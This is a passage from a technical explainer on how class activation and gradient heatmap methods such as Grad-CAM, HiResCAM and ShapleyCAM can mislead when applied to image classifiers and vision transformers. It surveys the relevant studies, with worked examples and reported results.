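Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, starts from the idea of dividing a score fairly among the positions in the last feature maps. He treats each position as a player in a game whose payoff is the score. If the score is replaced by its linear approximation at the current activations, the Shapley value of a position is the sum, over all feature maps, of the derivative times the activation at that position. This is HiResCAM, which is equivalent to Gradient × Input applied to feature maps. Grad-CAM gives the same values if the derivative is the same at every position in a map, as in the networks for which CAM was designed.

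ShapleyCAM adds a correction for curvature. In place of the gradient, it uses

gradient − ½ · (activations × matrix of second derivatives)

and otherwise proceeds like Grad-CAM, with one extra backward pass. The effect of the correction is easy to check on the earlier example of x1·x2 at (10, 1), where Gradient × Input gave 10 and 10. The gradient is (1, 10), and the correction subtracts half of (1, 10), which leaves (0.5, 5). Multiplied by the inputs, this gives 5 and 5, the same even split as Integrated Gradients.

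On real networks, the correction made little difference. Cai used a combined measure out of 100, which is higher for maps that are compact and stable and that preserve the network's confidence when only the marked region is left. On ResNet-50, ShapleyCAM got 78.77, Grad-CAM 78.64, and a map with random weights 48.77. A small gain is expected because only average pooling and a linear layer follow ResNet-50's last feature maps, so the class score has no curvature to correct. Only the logarithm of the probability, which Cai adds to the class score, is curved.

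In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review 57 papers that propose or analyse such methods. They regard Grad-CAM and its close relatives as the fastest and most convenient tools for a first diagnosis, and find that methods without gradients are often more faithful or better at locating objects, but slower. They credit ShapleyCAM with a firmer theoretical basis, though it requires second derivatives and a further choice about what to differentiate. They repeat the original explanation that Grad-CAM++'s weighting helps with multiple objects, which is hard to reconcile with coefficients that barely vary. Their main conclusion is that the heatmaps are not interchangeable, because each method measures something different.

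### Networks without feature maps

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. The tokens exchange information through attention in every layer. The standard design adds one token that doesn't represent a patch, and the final classifier uses only this token.

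To apply Grad-CAM, programmers arrange the patch tokens in a grid and treat each token entry, taken across the grid, as a feature map. In the last layer, this can produce a blank heatmap, because the patch tokens no longer affect the score after the final attention step and their derivatives are therefore zero. Common software avoids the problem by using the tokens from before a layer's attention step. Other options include choosing a different layer or a different point within it, using the attention weights instead of the tokens, or taking the derivatives from the extra token instead of averaging over the patches.

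In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one standard transformer and one picture. For a photograph of a terrier, some maps marked the dog, some marked its surroundings, and some looked almost like negatives of the maps that marked the dog. A researcher could pick the most convincing map, knowingly or not, and readers could not tell.

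Wall and colleagues also examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on such networks. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM at all. Only 26 either justified their version or cited work that had explicitly applied the method to transformers. Wall and colleagues want researchers to state which version they used, but don't recommend one over the others.

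Some transformers, such as Swin, suit Grad-CAM better. Swin processes the image in local windows and keeps its tokens in a grid that becomes coarser from stage to stage, much like the feature maps of a convolutional network. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) confirmed on images of semiconductor wafers that Grad-CAM can be used with Swin, but its heatmaps for a plain vision transformer were blank. For the plain transformer they used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information reaches the extra token.

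Convolutional networks did not always produce good maps either. For one of them, Grad-CAM highlighted almost the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. Jia and colleagues then tested faithfulness by zeroing the pixels that each method ranked highest and measuring how quickly the network's confidence fell. Attention rollout on the plain transformer did far better than Grad-CAM on the other networks. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order of the networks reversed.

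## Two networks with the same predictions and different gradients

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient method usually start from a class score, but many different sets of scores lead to the same predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observed that one can add any function g(x) of the image to a network's scores without changing its probabilities, as long as every class gets the same g(x). If s_c is the score of class c, the proof takes two lines:

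exp(s_c + g) / Σ_k exp(s_k + g) = exp(g)·exp(s_c) / (exp(g)·Σ_k exp(s_k)) = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

∇(s_c + g) = ∇s_c + ∇g

In the first line, the common factor exp(g) cancels, so softmax returns the same probability as before, a property called shift invariance. This holds for every image, so the gradients of the probabilities stay the same too. In the second line, the score's gradient gains the gradient of g, which can be anything.

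### A feature that affects only the scores

Suppose a network has three inputs and two classes, with scores of 2·x1 and x2. A second network adds 10·x3 to both scores. At the input (1, 1, 1), they compare as follows:

| | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Score of class 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Score of class 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Gradient of the score of class 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 10) |
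| Gradient of the probability of class 1 | (0.393, −0.197, 0) | (0.393, −0.197, 0) |

In a heatmap of score gradients from the altered network, x3 would be five times as bright as x1, although x3 doesn't affect any prediction. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, 2·x1 − x2, so its gradient is proportional to (2, −1, 0) in both networks.

Even in the original network, a heatmap for class 1 misses the effect of x2. The class 1 score has a derivative of zero with respect to x2, but raising x2 from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of class 1 from 0.73 to 0.50 because it raises the score of the other class, which the heatmap does not use.

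Methods that make larger changes to the input have the same problem if they measure the score. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline attributes 10 of the altered score's 12 points to x3. Setting x3 to zero lowers that score from 12 to 2 but leaves the probability at 0.731. An erasure test that records the score would therefore confirm the false heatmap. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy in these tests.

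A shift doesn't require an extra input. In the cat and dog network, we can add 1 to the weight of map 1 for both classes. The cat score rises from 0.25 to 1.25 and the dog score from 0.45 to 1.45, so the probability of "dog" is still 0.55. But in the class activation map for "dog", the value of the cell with the cat rises from −1.2 to 2.8, almost as high as the 3 in the cell with the dog. This map still divides the dog score exactly among the cells. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) raises the same objection to HiResCAM, and notes that it doesn't apply to two-class networks with a single score, because that score already compares the two classes.

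### A demonstration on VGG19

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer across all feature maps, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every class score.

They then computed Grad-CAM maps for a photograph with a soccer ball. The original network's score-based map marked the ball, while the altered network's marked the upper left corner of the picture. For the class "maze", the original network's map marked the lines drawn on the grass, and the altered network's map marked the same corner. A photograph of a dog gave a similar result. The probability-based maps were the same for both networks in all these cases.

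Lerma and Lucas show only a few pictures, but the proof guarantees that the probability-based maps stay the same for all others. The pictures also show that a shift can be large enough to dominate a heatmap completely. In Birchfield's experiment with the white square, a bright corner correctly showed what the network relied on, but here the bright corner has no bearing on how the network classifies any image.

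Lerma and Lucas warn that someone with access to a model repository could make such a change, and that it would be hard to notice because the predictions stay the same. Comparing the altered network's raw scores with the original's would reveal the change, but most users have no reason to look at raw scores.

### What to differentiate instead

The obvious remedy is to differentiate a quantity that a common shift does not affect. There are several, and they answer different questions:

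| Quantity | Question | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Why this class, taken on its own? | Changes with any common shift |
| Probability | Why this class and not the others? | Gradient vanishes when the probability is close to 0 or 1 |
| Log-probability | Why this class and not the others? | Gradient vanishes when the probability is close to 1 |
| Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) | Why this class and not the others? | A single strong rival can dominate the map |
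| Difference between two scores | Why this class rather than that one? | The user must choose the rival, and evidence for both classes drops out |

The probability, log-probability and log-odds are closely related. Cai's formula for probability-based maps holds for gradients too, and one can rewrite it as

∇p = p · (1 − p) · [ ∇s_c − Σ α_k · ∇s_k ], summed over all other classes k

where p is the probability of class c and α_k is the share of class k in the probability that remains for the other classes. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, call the expression in brackets a weighted contrast. It is also the gradient of the log-odds. The gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p) times the bracket. For a given image, the three gradients therefore differ only by a constant factor, which disappears when software scales the heatmap.

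This explains a result in the companion paper by Lerma and Lucas (2023), *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* In their example, Grad-CAM maps from probabilities and log-probabilities looked almost identical. The maps did differ for a variant that combines gradients from a series of images between a baseline and the input, because the factor changes from one image to the next.

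The factor p · (1 − p) shrinks quickly as the probability approaches 1. With two classes, it is 0.197 when one score exceeds the other by 1, and 0.000045 when the difference is 10. Scaling the map would undo this in exact arithmetic. But networks commonly store numbers to about seven digits, and at that precision the probability in Cai's axolotl picture rounds to 1.

Saturation also hides the effect of removing a feature. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a prediction supported by two redundant cues. Removing one of them might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper proposes explaining the log-odds instead of the probability.

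The log-probability works well when a class's probability is close to zero. In the adversarial picture that VGG-16 classified as an airliner, the gradient of the log-probability of "tiger cat" is almost exactly the gradient of the cat score minus the airliner score. A map based on it would therefore include the evidence for "airliner".

Experiments have not settled whether probabilities or scores work better for each method. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with scores because of the vanishing gradient. Integrated Gradients was designed to cope with saturation, so it is less affected by this problem. Consistent with this, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that switching a variant of Integrated Gradients from probabilities to scores made it worse in all nine combinations of data set and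 classifier. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities, while integration-based methods did better with scores.

Some of the confusion comes from software. Wang and Wang point out that PyTorch classifiers usually output scores, without applying the softmax. As a result, people often apply Integrated Gradients to scores, although its inventors defined it for probabilities. Anyone who publishes a heatmap should therefore state which quantity it explains.

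### Telling two birds apart

Wang and Wang argue that people who ask why a network chose a class usually want to know why it didn't choose another. In their example, a network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.731 for "northern fulmar" and 0.221 for "black-footed albatross". The score-based Grad-CAM maps for both classes marked the bird. They then blurred the pixels with negative values in the albatross map. This should have raised the albatross's probability, but it fell below 0.05. When they used the weighted contrast to choose which pixels to blur, the probability rose to 0.835.

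Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments with their own code. They took bird pictures in which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1 and blurred everything except the regions that favoured that class. The second class's average share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with score-based maps, and to 0.759 with probability-based maps.

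In another test, on nine ImageNet networks, they changed the pixels slightly in the direction of each gradient. Following the score gradient raised the score, while following the probability gradient raised the probability and the accuracy. The definitions almost guarantee this result, so it doesn't show that either gradient is more faithful in general. But the difference matters to users who want to know what would change the predicted label.

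Using the difference between two class scores lets the user choose which class to compare against. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares the blue grosbeak with the grandala, another blue bird that differs from it mainly in wing colour. Ordinary Grad-CAM marks the blue body for both species because the blue body raises both scores. Differentiating the grosbeak score minus part of the grandala score moves the heatmap to the wings. This requires the network's score for the grandala but no picture of one.

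To measure the benefit, Zhang and colleagues hid the brightest 5% of pixels and recorded how much further confidence fell for the target class than for the most similar class. On a collection of 525 bird species, this gap was modestly larger for their method (0.192) than for Grad-CAM (0.174). By default, they subtract only 0.6 times the similar class's score, since subtracting less keeps more of the whole object in the map. This leaves 40% of any shift shared by both scores, so the method only partly addresses Srinivas and Fleuret's objection.

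### Does ordinary training produce a common shift?

The argument proves that a network's predictions do not determine its score gradients. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces networks with a large common shift, and there is good reason to expect that ordinary training does not.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) studied how symmetries such as shift invariance constrain training. If a feature feeds into the last layer, raising its weights for all the classes by the same amount shifts every score equally, without changing the training error. The changes to these weights therefore add up to zero in each step of gradient descent, so the sum of the weights keeps its starting value. That value is usually small, because programmers initialise the weights with random numbers centred on zero.

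Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Kunin and colleagues derived that the sum then decays exponentially towards zero, and the sums they measured in a VGG-16 network closely followed the predicted curves. The decay can be slow. With the learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001 from one of their experiments, the sum takes about 69,000 steps to halve. Their derivation doesn't cover training methods such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately.

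If these sums are zero for every feature and for the biases, the class scores average zero for every image, whatever the earlier layers compute. Lerma and Lucas argue that further training would not remove the shift they added to VGG19, because the training error does not depend on it. This is true of a fixed multiplier like their 10, but weight decay would gradually remove a shift stored in ordinary last-layer weights, like the one in the cat and dog network.

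In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) computed Grad-CAM maps for 5,000 ImageNet pictures on four ordinary networks, then subtracted the average score of the other classes from the target score and computed the maps again. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference between the two sets of maps was below 0.001. Eriksson and colleagues also found the two kinds of map extremely similar. We would expect this if the scores average zero, because subtracting the average of the others then only multiplies the target score by a constant.

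An ordinary Grad-CAM map therefore shows, in effect, which regions favor a class over the average class. This may be why the maps for the albatross and the fulmar both covered the bird. The two seabirds share many features that set them apart from the average bird.

Piland and colleagues also subtracted an aggregate dominated by the highest-scoring other classes from the class score. The result has the same gradient as the log-odds. This changed the maps much more, with a root-mean-square difference of about 0.08 on one network and 0.25 to 0.29 on the other three. So the choice of what to differentiate matters even in networks whose scores nobody has tampered with.

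People can also fine-tune a network deliberately to change its heatmaps. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) did this in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, and changed the heatmaps radically with little loss of accuracy.

Differentiating the probability is guaranteed to give two networks the same gradient only if their probabilities are *exactly* the same. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, rapid oscillation, ε·sin(m·x), to the training error for a class, which is the negative log of the class's probability. If ε is 0.001 and m is 10,000, the error changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by 10. A smooth network has no such oscillations, but when a network is very confident, the true gradient of the error is close to zero, and small irregularities left over from training can outweigh it.

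Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid score gradients where possible. But they were also puzzled that these gradients, which could in principle look like anything, so often follow the objects in a photograph. They suspect that the scores encode a model of the images themselves. A near-zero average score is only a partial explanation, because it limits the shift that all classes share but doesn't explain why the differences between the scores should follow the shape of a dog.

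## A network that cannot see the bottom of its image

Even when the score is the right quantity to explain, Grad-CAM can mark a region that has no influence on it. This happens because Grad-CAM averages the score's derivatives with respect to each feature map, which gives every position in the map the same weight.

Two cells are enough to show the problem. Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has a single feature map, with a value of 1 in the top cell and 3 in the bottom cell. The final layer multiplies the top cell by 1 and the bottom cell by 0, so the score is 1 and the network is blind to the bottom. HiResCAM, the variant that keeps a separate derivative for each cell, gives a very different map from Grad-CAM:

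| | Top cell | Bottom cell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 | |
| Derivative of the score | 1 | 0 | |
| Grad-CAM (average derivative × activation) | 0.5·1 = 0.5 | 0.5·3 = 1.5 | 2 |
| HiResCAM (own derivative × activation) | 1·1 = 1 | 0·3 = 0 | 1 |

Grad-CAM puts three quarters of the heat on the bottom cell, which has no effect on the score. If the bottom activation rose to 30, the score would still be 1, but Grad-CAM would give the bottom cell a value of 15, and the top cell would almost disappear after scaling. The HiResCAM values would stay the same.

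Averaging can also hide evidence that the network uses. If the activations are 3 and 1 and the weights are 2 and −2, the score is 6 − 2 = 4. The derivatives equal the weights, so they average zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. HiResCAM doesn't average the derivatives, and its map has the values 6 and −2.

### Cutting off the lowest rows

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested whether this happens in a trained network. They removed the last pooling step from the VGG-16 design, which left 256 final feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. They then trained the network on ImageNet while keeping the first fully connected layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero. As a result, pixels in the lowest 54 of the image's 224 rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect any score.

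The network still classified images well. The correct class was among its first five choices for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut, and was its first choice for 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

They then made two test sets of 100 images each, one per kind of animal, with an animal in both the visible and the invisible part. For the first set, they pasted the top 170 rows of one photograph above the bottom 54 rows of another of the same class. This left an obvious seam, so for the second set they used an image generator to make pictures of two animals of the same kind, one on top of the other, and cropped them so that the lower animal lay mostly in the invisible strip.

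To measure the heat in that strip, they squared the brightness of each pixel in the heatmap, divided the total for the strip by the total for the whole map, and took the square root. The table gives the averages, multiplied by 100:

| Method | How it weights a feature map | Pasted photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | Ignores the class and shows the main pattern in the activations | 51.7 | 55.8 |
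| Opti-CAM | Searches for weights whose map, used as a mask, keeps the score high | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Adjusted average of the positive derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average of the derivatives, with more influence for active cells | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Plain average of the derivatives | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score when the whole map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
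| Score-CAM | Score of the image when the map masks it | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | Separate derivative for every cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The square root makes these numbers look large. A value of 22.7 means that about 5% of the squared brightness lies in the strip. A uniform map would score 49, so Grad-CAM did favour the animal that the network could see. EigenCAM did no better than a uniform map, which is understandable because it ignores what the later layers do with the activations.

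In another respect the measure is lenient. The cut disconnected nine of the fourteen rows of cells, but the measure counts only heat in the lowest 54 pixel rows against a method. It leaves out heat from the disconnected cells further up, which also depends on activations that have no effect on the score.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients, but they failed too, because they also give each feature map a single weight. Both base that weight on the map's measured effect on the score, then apply it to the whole map. In the two-cell example, setting the map to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0, so Ablation-CAM correctly gives the map a positive weight. But the resulting heatmap has the same values as the map, 1 at the top and 3 at the bottom, and after scaling it is identical to Grad-CAM's.

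### The same fault before any training

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling, and a single linear layer with a separate weight for every cell. They draw the weights at random from a bell curve with mean zero and variance τ², then set those that read the lower half of the maps to zero. If V is greater than 20, the average Grad-CAM value of a cell, taken over all random draws, is at least

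(V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/(16π)) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

Here hw is the number of cells in a feature map before pooling, and h′w′ is the number after it. The last factor, ‖m‖, is the square root of the summed squares of the pixels under the filter at that position, so it is zero only if the patch is black. No term depends on whether the cell is in the half that the network reads, so the bound is the same for a blind cell and a visible one with the same brightness.

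Grad-CAM's weight for each map is an average of random numbers, so it is as likely to be negative as positive. At any one cell, the weighted sum over all maps is therefore also equally likely to be positive or negative, and it tends to be further from zero where the activations are larger. Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets the negative sums to zero and keeps the positive ones, so the average is positive.

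A given blind cell therefore stays dark in about half of the random networks and lights up in the other half. The theorem shows that nothing in Grad-CAM keeps heat out of the blind half, but it does not predict a bright patch there every time. (The 20 comes from a rough step in the proof. The average is positive with fewer filters as well.)

Random weights are a limitation because people want explanations of trained networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research showing that some networks stay close to their starting weights during training, but the experiment with the trained VGG is better evidence.

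They also defend the restriction to one linear layer by noting that most designs since ResNet end in one. This is less convincing because the linear layer in a ResNet takes the average of each feature map as input, so it has no separate weights for the lower half that could be set to zero. The network in the theorem is closer to the older VGG design with two layers removed.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

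Draelos and Carin (2020) had already identified averaging as the problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They observed that each feature map enters the Grad-CAM sum with its pattern of high and low values either kept or reversed. A single weight cannot represent a map that the network uses as evidence for a class in one place and against it in another.

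Their guarantee covers networks in which one fully connected layer reads the last feature maps directly. If w_k(i, j) is the weight for the cell at position (i, j) of map k, and b is the bias, then

score = Σ_ij [ Σ_k w_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j) ] + b

The derivative of the score with respect to each activation is that activation's weight, so the expression in square brackets is the HiResCAM value at that position. Class activation mapping uses the same rearrangement, but with one weight per map instead of one per cell. The HiResCAM values add up to the score minus the bias, and a cell with a positive value raised the score.

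The guarantee does not hold for networks with several fully connected layers. For the unit ReLU(a + b − 4) with a and b both at 3, HiResCAM gives each cell 3, although the output is only 2. The blind VGG has three fully connected layers, so the guarantee does not apply to it. HiResCAM was still certain to score zero there, because a cell with no path to the score has a derivative of zero, whatever layers come later.

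Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on photographs of 20 kinds of object, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that they had altered to end in one fully connected layer without average pooling. They measured each map's distance from "the locations the model used", which they defined by the same formula as HiResCAM. They report that this distance was always zero for HiResCAM and never zero for Grad-CAM, but because of that definition, the comparison only measures how far apart the two maps are.

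Their test with people is more informative. Online workers compared 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet and judged which highlighted area was bigger, which was smoother and which was more focused on the object. For most classes they chose Grad-CAM on all three questions. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM area bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM area bigger in 14%. Grad-CAM maps from this network also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, at 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM.

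So the less faithful map was the more plausible one. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with an object should never be used to measure correctness, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a good explanation would then mark the tracks. They suggest using Grad-CAM to outline objects, where it helps that the map spreads beyond the evidence, and HiResCAM to find out what a network did.

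### Networks in which averaging does no harm

Many common classifiers, including the standard ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet, average each final feature map over all positions and then apply a single linear layer, as class activation mapping requires. The score's derivatives with respect to the activations in a map are then all equal, so averaging them loses nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap. This is still true if more layers follow the pooling, because each activation affects the score only through the average of its map.

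*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps strikingly similar on MobileNetV2. The network normally ends in global average pooling, which is a more likely explanation than the one the paper gives, the small size of the last feature maps (7 by 7 cells). The two-cell example shows that the two methods can disagree even on a smaller map.

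In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and Schiele report an independent test that seems at first to show that ResNets have the fault too. They arranged four photographs in a square, with the same class in the top left and bottom right corners, and connected the score for the top left photograph to that quarter only. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the class. Gradient × Input and Layer-CAM, which also keeps derivatives separate for each cell, did not mark the disconnected one. The results were similar for VGG19, ResNet-152 and several other networks.

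However, Rao and colleagues had to build this test by replacing the pooling over the whole image with separate pooling for each quarter, and an ordinary ResNet has no disconnected quarter. When they gave the networks access to all four photographs, Grad-CAM and Gradient × Input, both applied to the last feature maps, located the right photograph about equally well.

The equality holds only for the layer that feeds the pooling directly. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) states this condition and proves that averaging otherwise loses information about how the score responds to the feature maps. In the two-cell example, Grad-CAM's weights imply that raising the bottom activation by 1 would raise the score by 0.5, but the true effect is zero.

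Even a single activation function between the chosen layer and the pooling breaks the equality. If it is a ReLU, its derivative is zero wherever the unit is off. This may be why Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found differences between the two methods on EfficientNet, which ends in global average pooling but applies an activation function after its last convolution. Taking the feature maps after the activation function avoids the problem.

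Averaging also matters in networks that assign a class to every pixel. Users usually want to explain such a network's answer for one region, so the derivatives differ from place to place. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) compared averaged and cell-by-cell derivatives on three of these networks. One of their tests started from a uniform image and put back the pixels that each map ranked highest within the region. The averaged version restored the most confidence, but they warn that this test tends to reward broad maps.

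### One cell, many pixels

HiResCAM's map of the blind VGG is also flawed. It is blank over the lower 61% of the image, but only the bottom 24% is invisible to the network. The map therefore omits a band of 82 pixel rows, more than a third of the image, where the pixels can affect the score.

The reason is that each convolution combines neighbouring cells, so the region of the image that can influence a cell, called its receptive field, grows from layer to layer. In the blind VGG, the lowest row of cells that the classifier reads is the fifth from the top. On the enlarged heatmap, this row corresponds to pixel rows 65 to 80, and interpolation spreads its heat down to row 88. But its cells can respond to pixels as far down as row 170. HiResCAM assigns the right derivatives to the cells, and the error arises when software enlarges the grid as if each cell described only the pixels underneath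 it.

This problem affects Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the original class activation mapping, and global average pooling does not remove it. A cell that responds strongly to a cat's ear may lie over the sofa beside it.

Pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field affect it more than those near the edge. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, measured how sensitive the last feature maps of VGG-16 are to each pixel, averaged over many images. The sensitivity closely followed a bell curve in both directions, with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels across and 33 down. In a 14 by 14 map, neighbouring cell centres are 16 pixels apart, and bilinear interpolation spreads a cell's value no further than that horizontally or vertically. By these figures, only about 14% of a cell's sensitivity falls inside the square where the heatmap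 draws its value.

Kim and colleagues therefore enlarge the map by spreading each cell's value over the image in the shape of the measured bell curve. They also keep a separate derivative for every cell, as HiResCAM does. In the blind VGG, a curve of this width would fill much of the empty band with heat. A bell curve has no edge, so a little heat would leak into the invisible strip, but at row 171 the heat from the lowest connected cells would be only about 1.3% of its peak.

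They tested the method by darkening each photograph according to its heatmap and measuring how much confidence the network lost. The average loss was 46.6% with Grad-CAM and 21.9% with their maps, but their maps also left more of the picture visible. When they kept half of the pixels for each method, the losses were 47.9% with Grad-CAM and 39.9% with their maps, so most of the original advantage came from the larger visible area.

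They also found that smoothing the cell-by-cell maps with a narrower Gaussian (standard deviation 20 pixels) made them look much like Grad-CAM maps. Averaging the derivatives thus looks similar to blurring, which is consistent with how Draelos and Carin's workers judged Grad-CAM maps, as bigger and smoother. But blurring spreads heat only to nearby pixels, while averaging can move it to any part of the image where the feature map is active.

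The link between cells and pixels is even weaker in vision transformers. Wall and colleagues caution that after attention has heavily mixed information across tokens, a token's position may no longer show where its information came from.

The coarse grid also limits how small an object a heatmap can locate. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that an object should cover about four cells, two in each direction, because a smaller one can fall between the cell centres, where the enlarged map cannot have its peak. Four cells cover 2% of the image on a 14 by 14 grid and 8% on a 7 by 7 grid, and 8% is larger than many of the brain tumours in their tests. When they added a map from an earlier, finer layer, the brightest point fell inside the object more often, by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and 1 for the largest. In their data, the extra layer began to help when objects covered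 fewer than roughly 3.3 to 4.5 cells.

But the averaging problem returns at an earlier layer, because the derivatives there differ between positions even in a ResNet. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues address this by keeping only the strongest spatial patterns in the derivatives. In single-layer tests on brain scans, their map's concentration of heat in the tumour was 2.19 times that of a uniform map, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. However, the strongest pattern accounts for only 30% to 35% of the squared size of the derivatives, and the first five together for less than 70%, so the method discards much of the information about how the network responds to its feature maps.

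## BlockMNIST: gradients that mark the wrong half of the image

The plain gradient does not average over positions, so it cannot mark a part of the image that has no connection to the score. But it can mark a connected part that contains no evidence for the class. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) showed this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* while testing an assumption behind most gradient heatmaps, that inputs with larger absolute derivatives matter more to the prediction.

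Testing this requires knowing which inputs matter. Nobody knows this for ordinary photographs, because a network may rely on the background as well as the object, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) also points out. Shah and colleagues therefore built a data set in which they chose where to place the evidence.

### A digit and a square

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and this digit determines the class. The other contains a square with two diagonals, which looks the same in both classes. The order of the two blocks is random.

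Shah and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a ResNet-18, and both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blacking out the half containing the square changed almost none of the predictions, so the predictions depended on the digit. But the gradients of the predicted class's score marked both halves of the image. They got the same result with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits at once.

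Other explanation methods had the same fault. Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion all marked the square as well as the digit, and so did SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image.

### Training against small changes

The gradients looked very different after adversarial training, a method for making networks resistant to adversarial images like the "airliner". For each training image, the program searches for the small change that most increases the network's error. Shah and colleagues searched in eight steps along the gradient of the error. The program then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly. A limit called ε caps the size of the change, measured either by the largest change to any single pixel or by the change's overall length.

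Networks trained this way, which researchers call robust, also classified 99.99% of the BlockMNIST images correctly. Their gradients marked the digit and left the half containing the square almost blank.

Other work describes a similar effect on more complicated images. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of adversarially trained face recognition models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports more concentrated attribution maps when programs that decode brain scans use adversarially trained image networks. These observations concern how the maps look, but on BlockMNIST the tidier map also showed more accurately where the evidence lay.

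### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues suspected that the ordinary networks' gradients marked the half with the square because other images have their digit there. They call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence lies in other images.

They tested the idea with a version of the data set in which the digit is always on top. Ordinary networks trained on this version had gradients that marked the digit and not the square. The square itself was the same as before, so its lines alone can't explain the marks in the original experiment. (One might expect a convolutional network to treat both positions alike. But when these networks saw images with the digit at the bottom, their accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, so they had learned where to look.)

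The derivatives are still correct when leakage occurs. A network that must detect a digit in either half will respond to new strokes in either half, and the gradient measures this sensitivity. Shah and colleagues concede that this seems natural in hindsight. A viewer who takes the bright square to be part of the reason for the prediction is mistaken.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) makes a version of that mistake. It repeats the experiment with an ordinary network that is 99.17% accurate, finds the same leakage with Integrated Gradients, and concludes that the network wrongly uses the square in its decisions. The blackout test is evidence against this conclusion, at least for the networks that Shah and colleagues trained. But the test recorded only the predicted class. The occlusion maps also marked the square, so covering parts of it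 must have changed the score, even if the predicted class rarely changed.

### Why one unit serves every position

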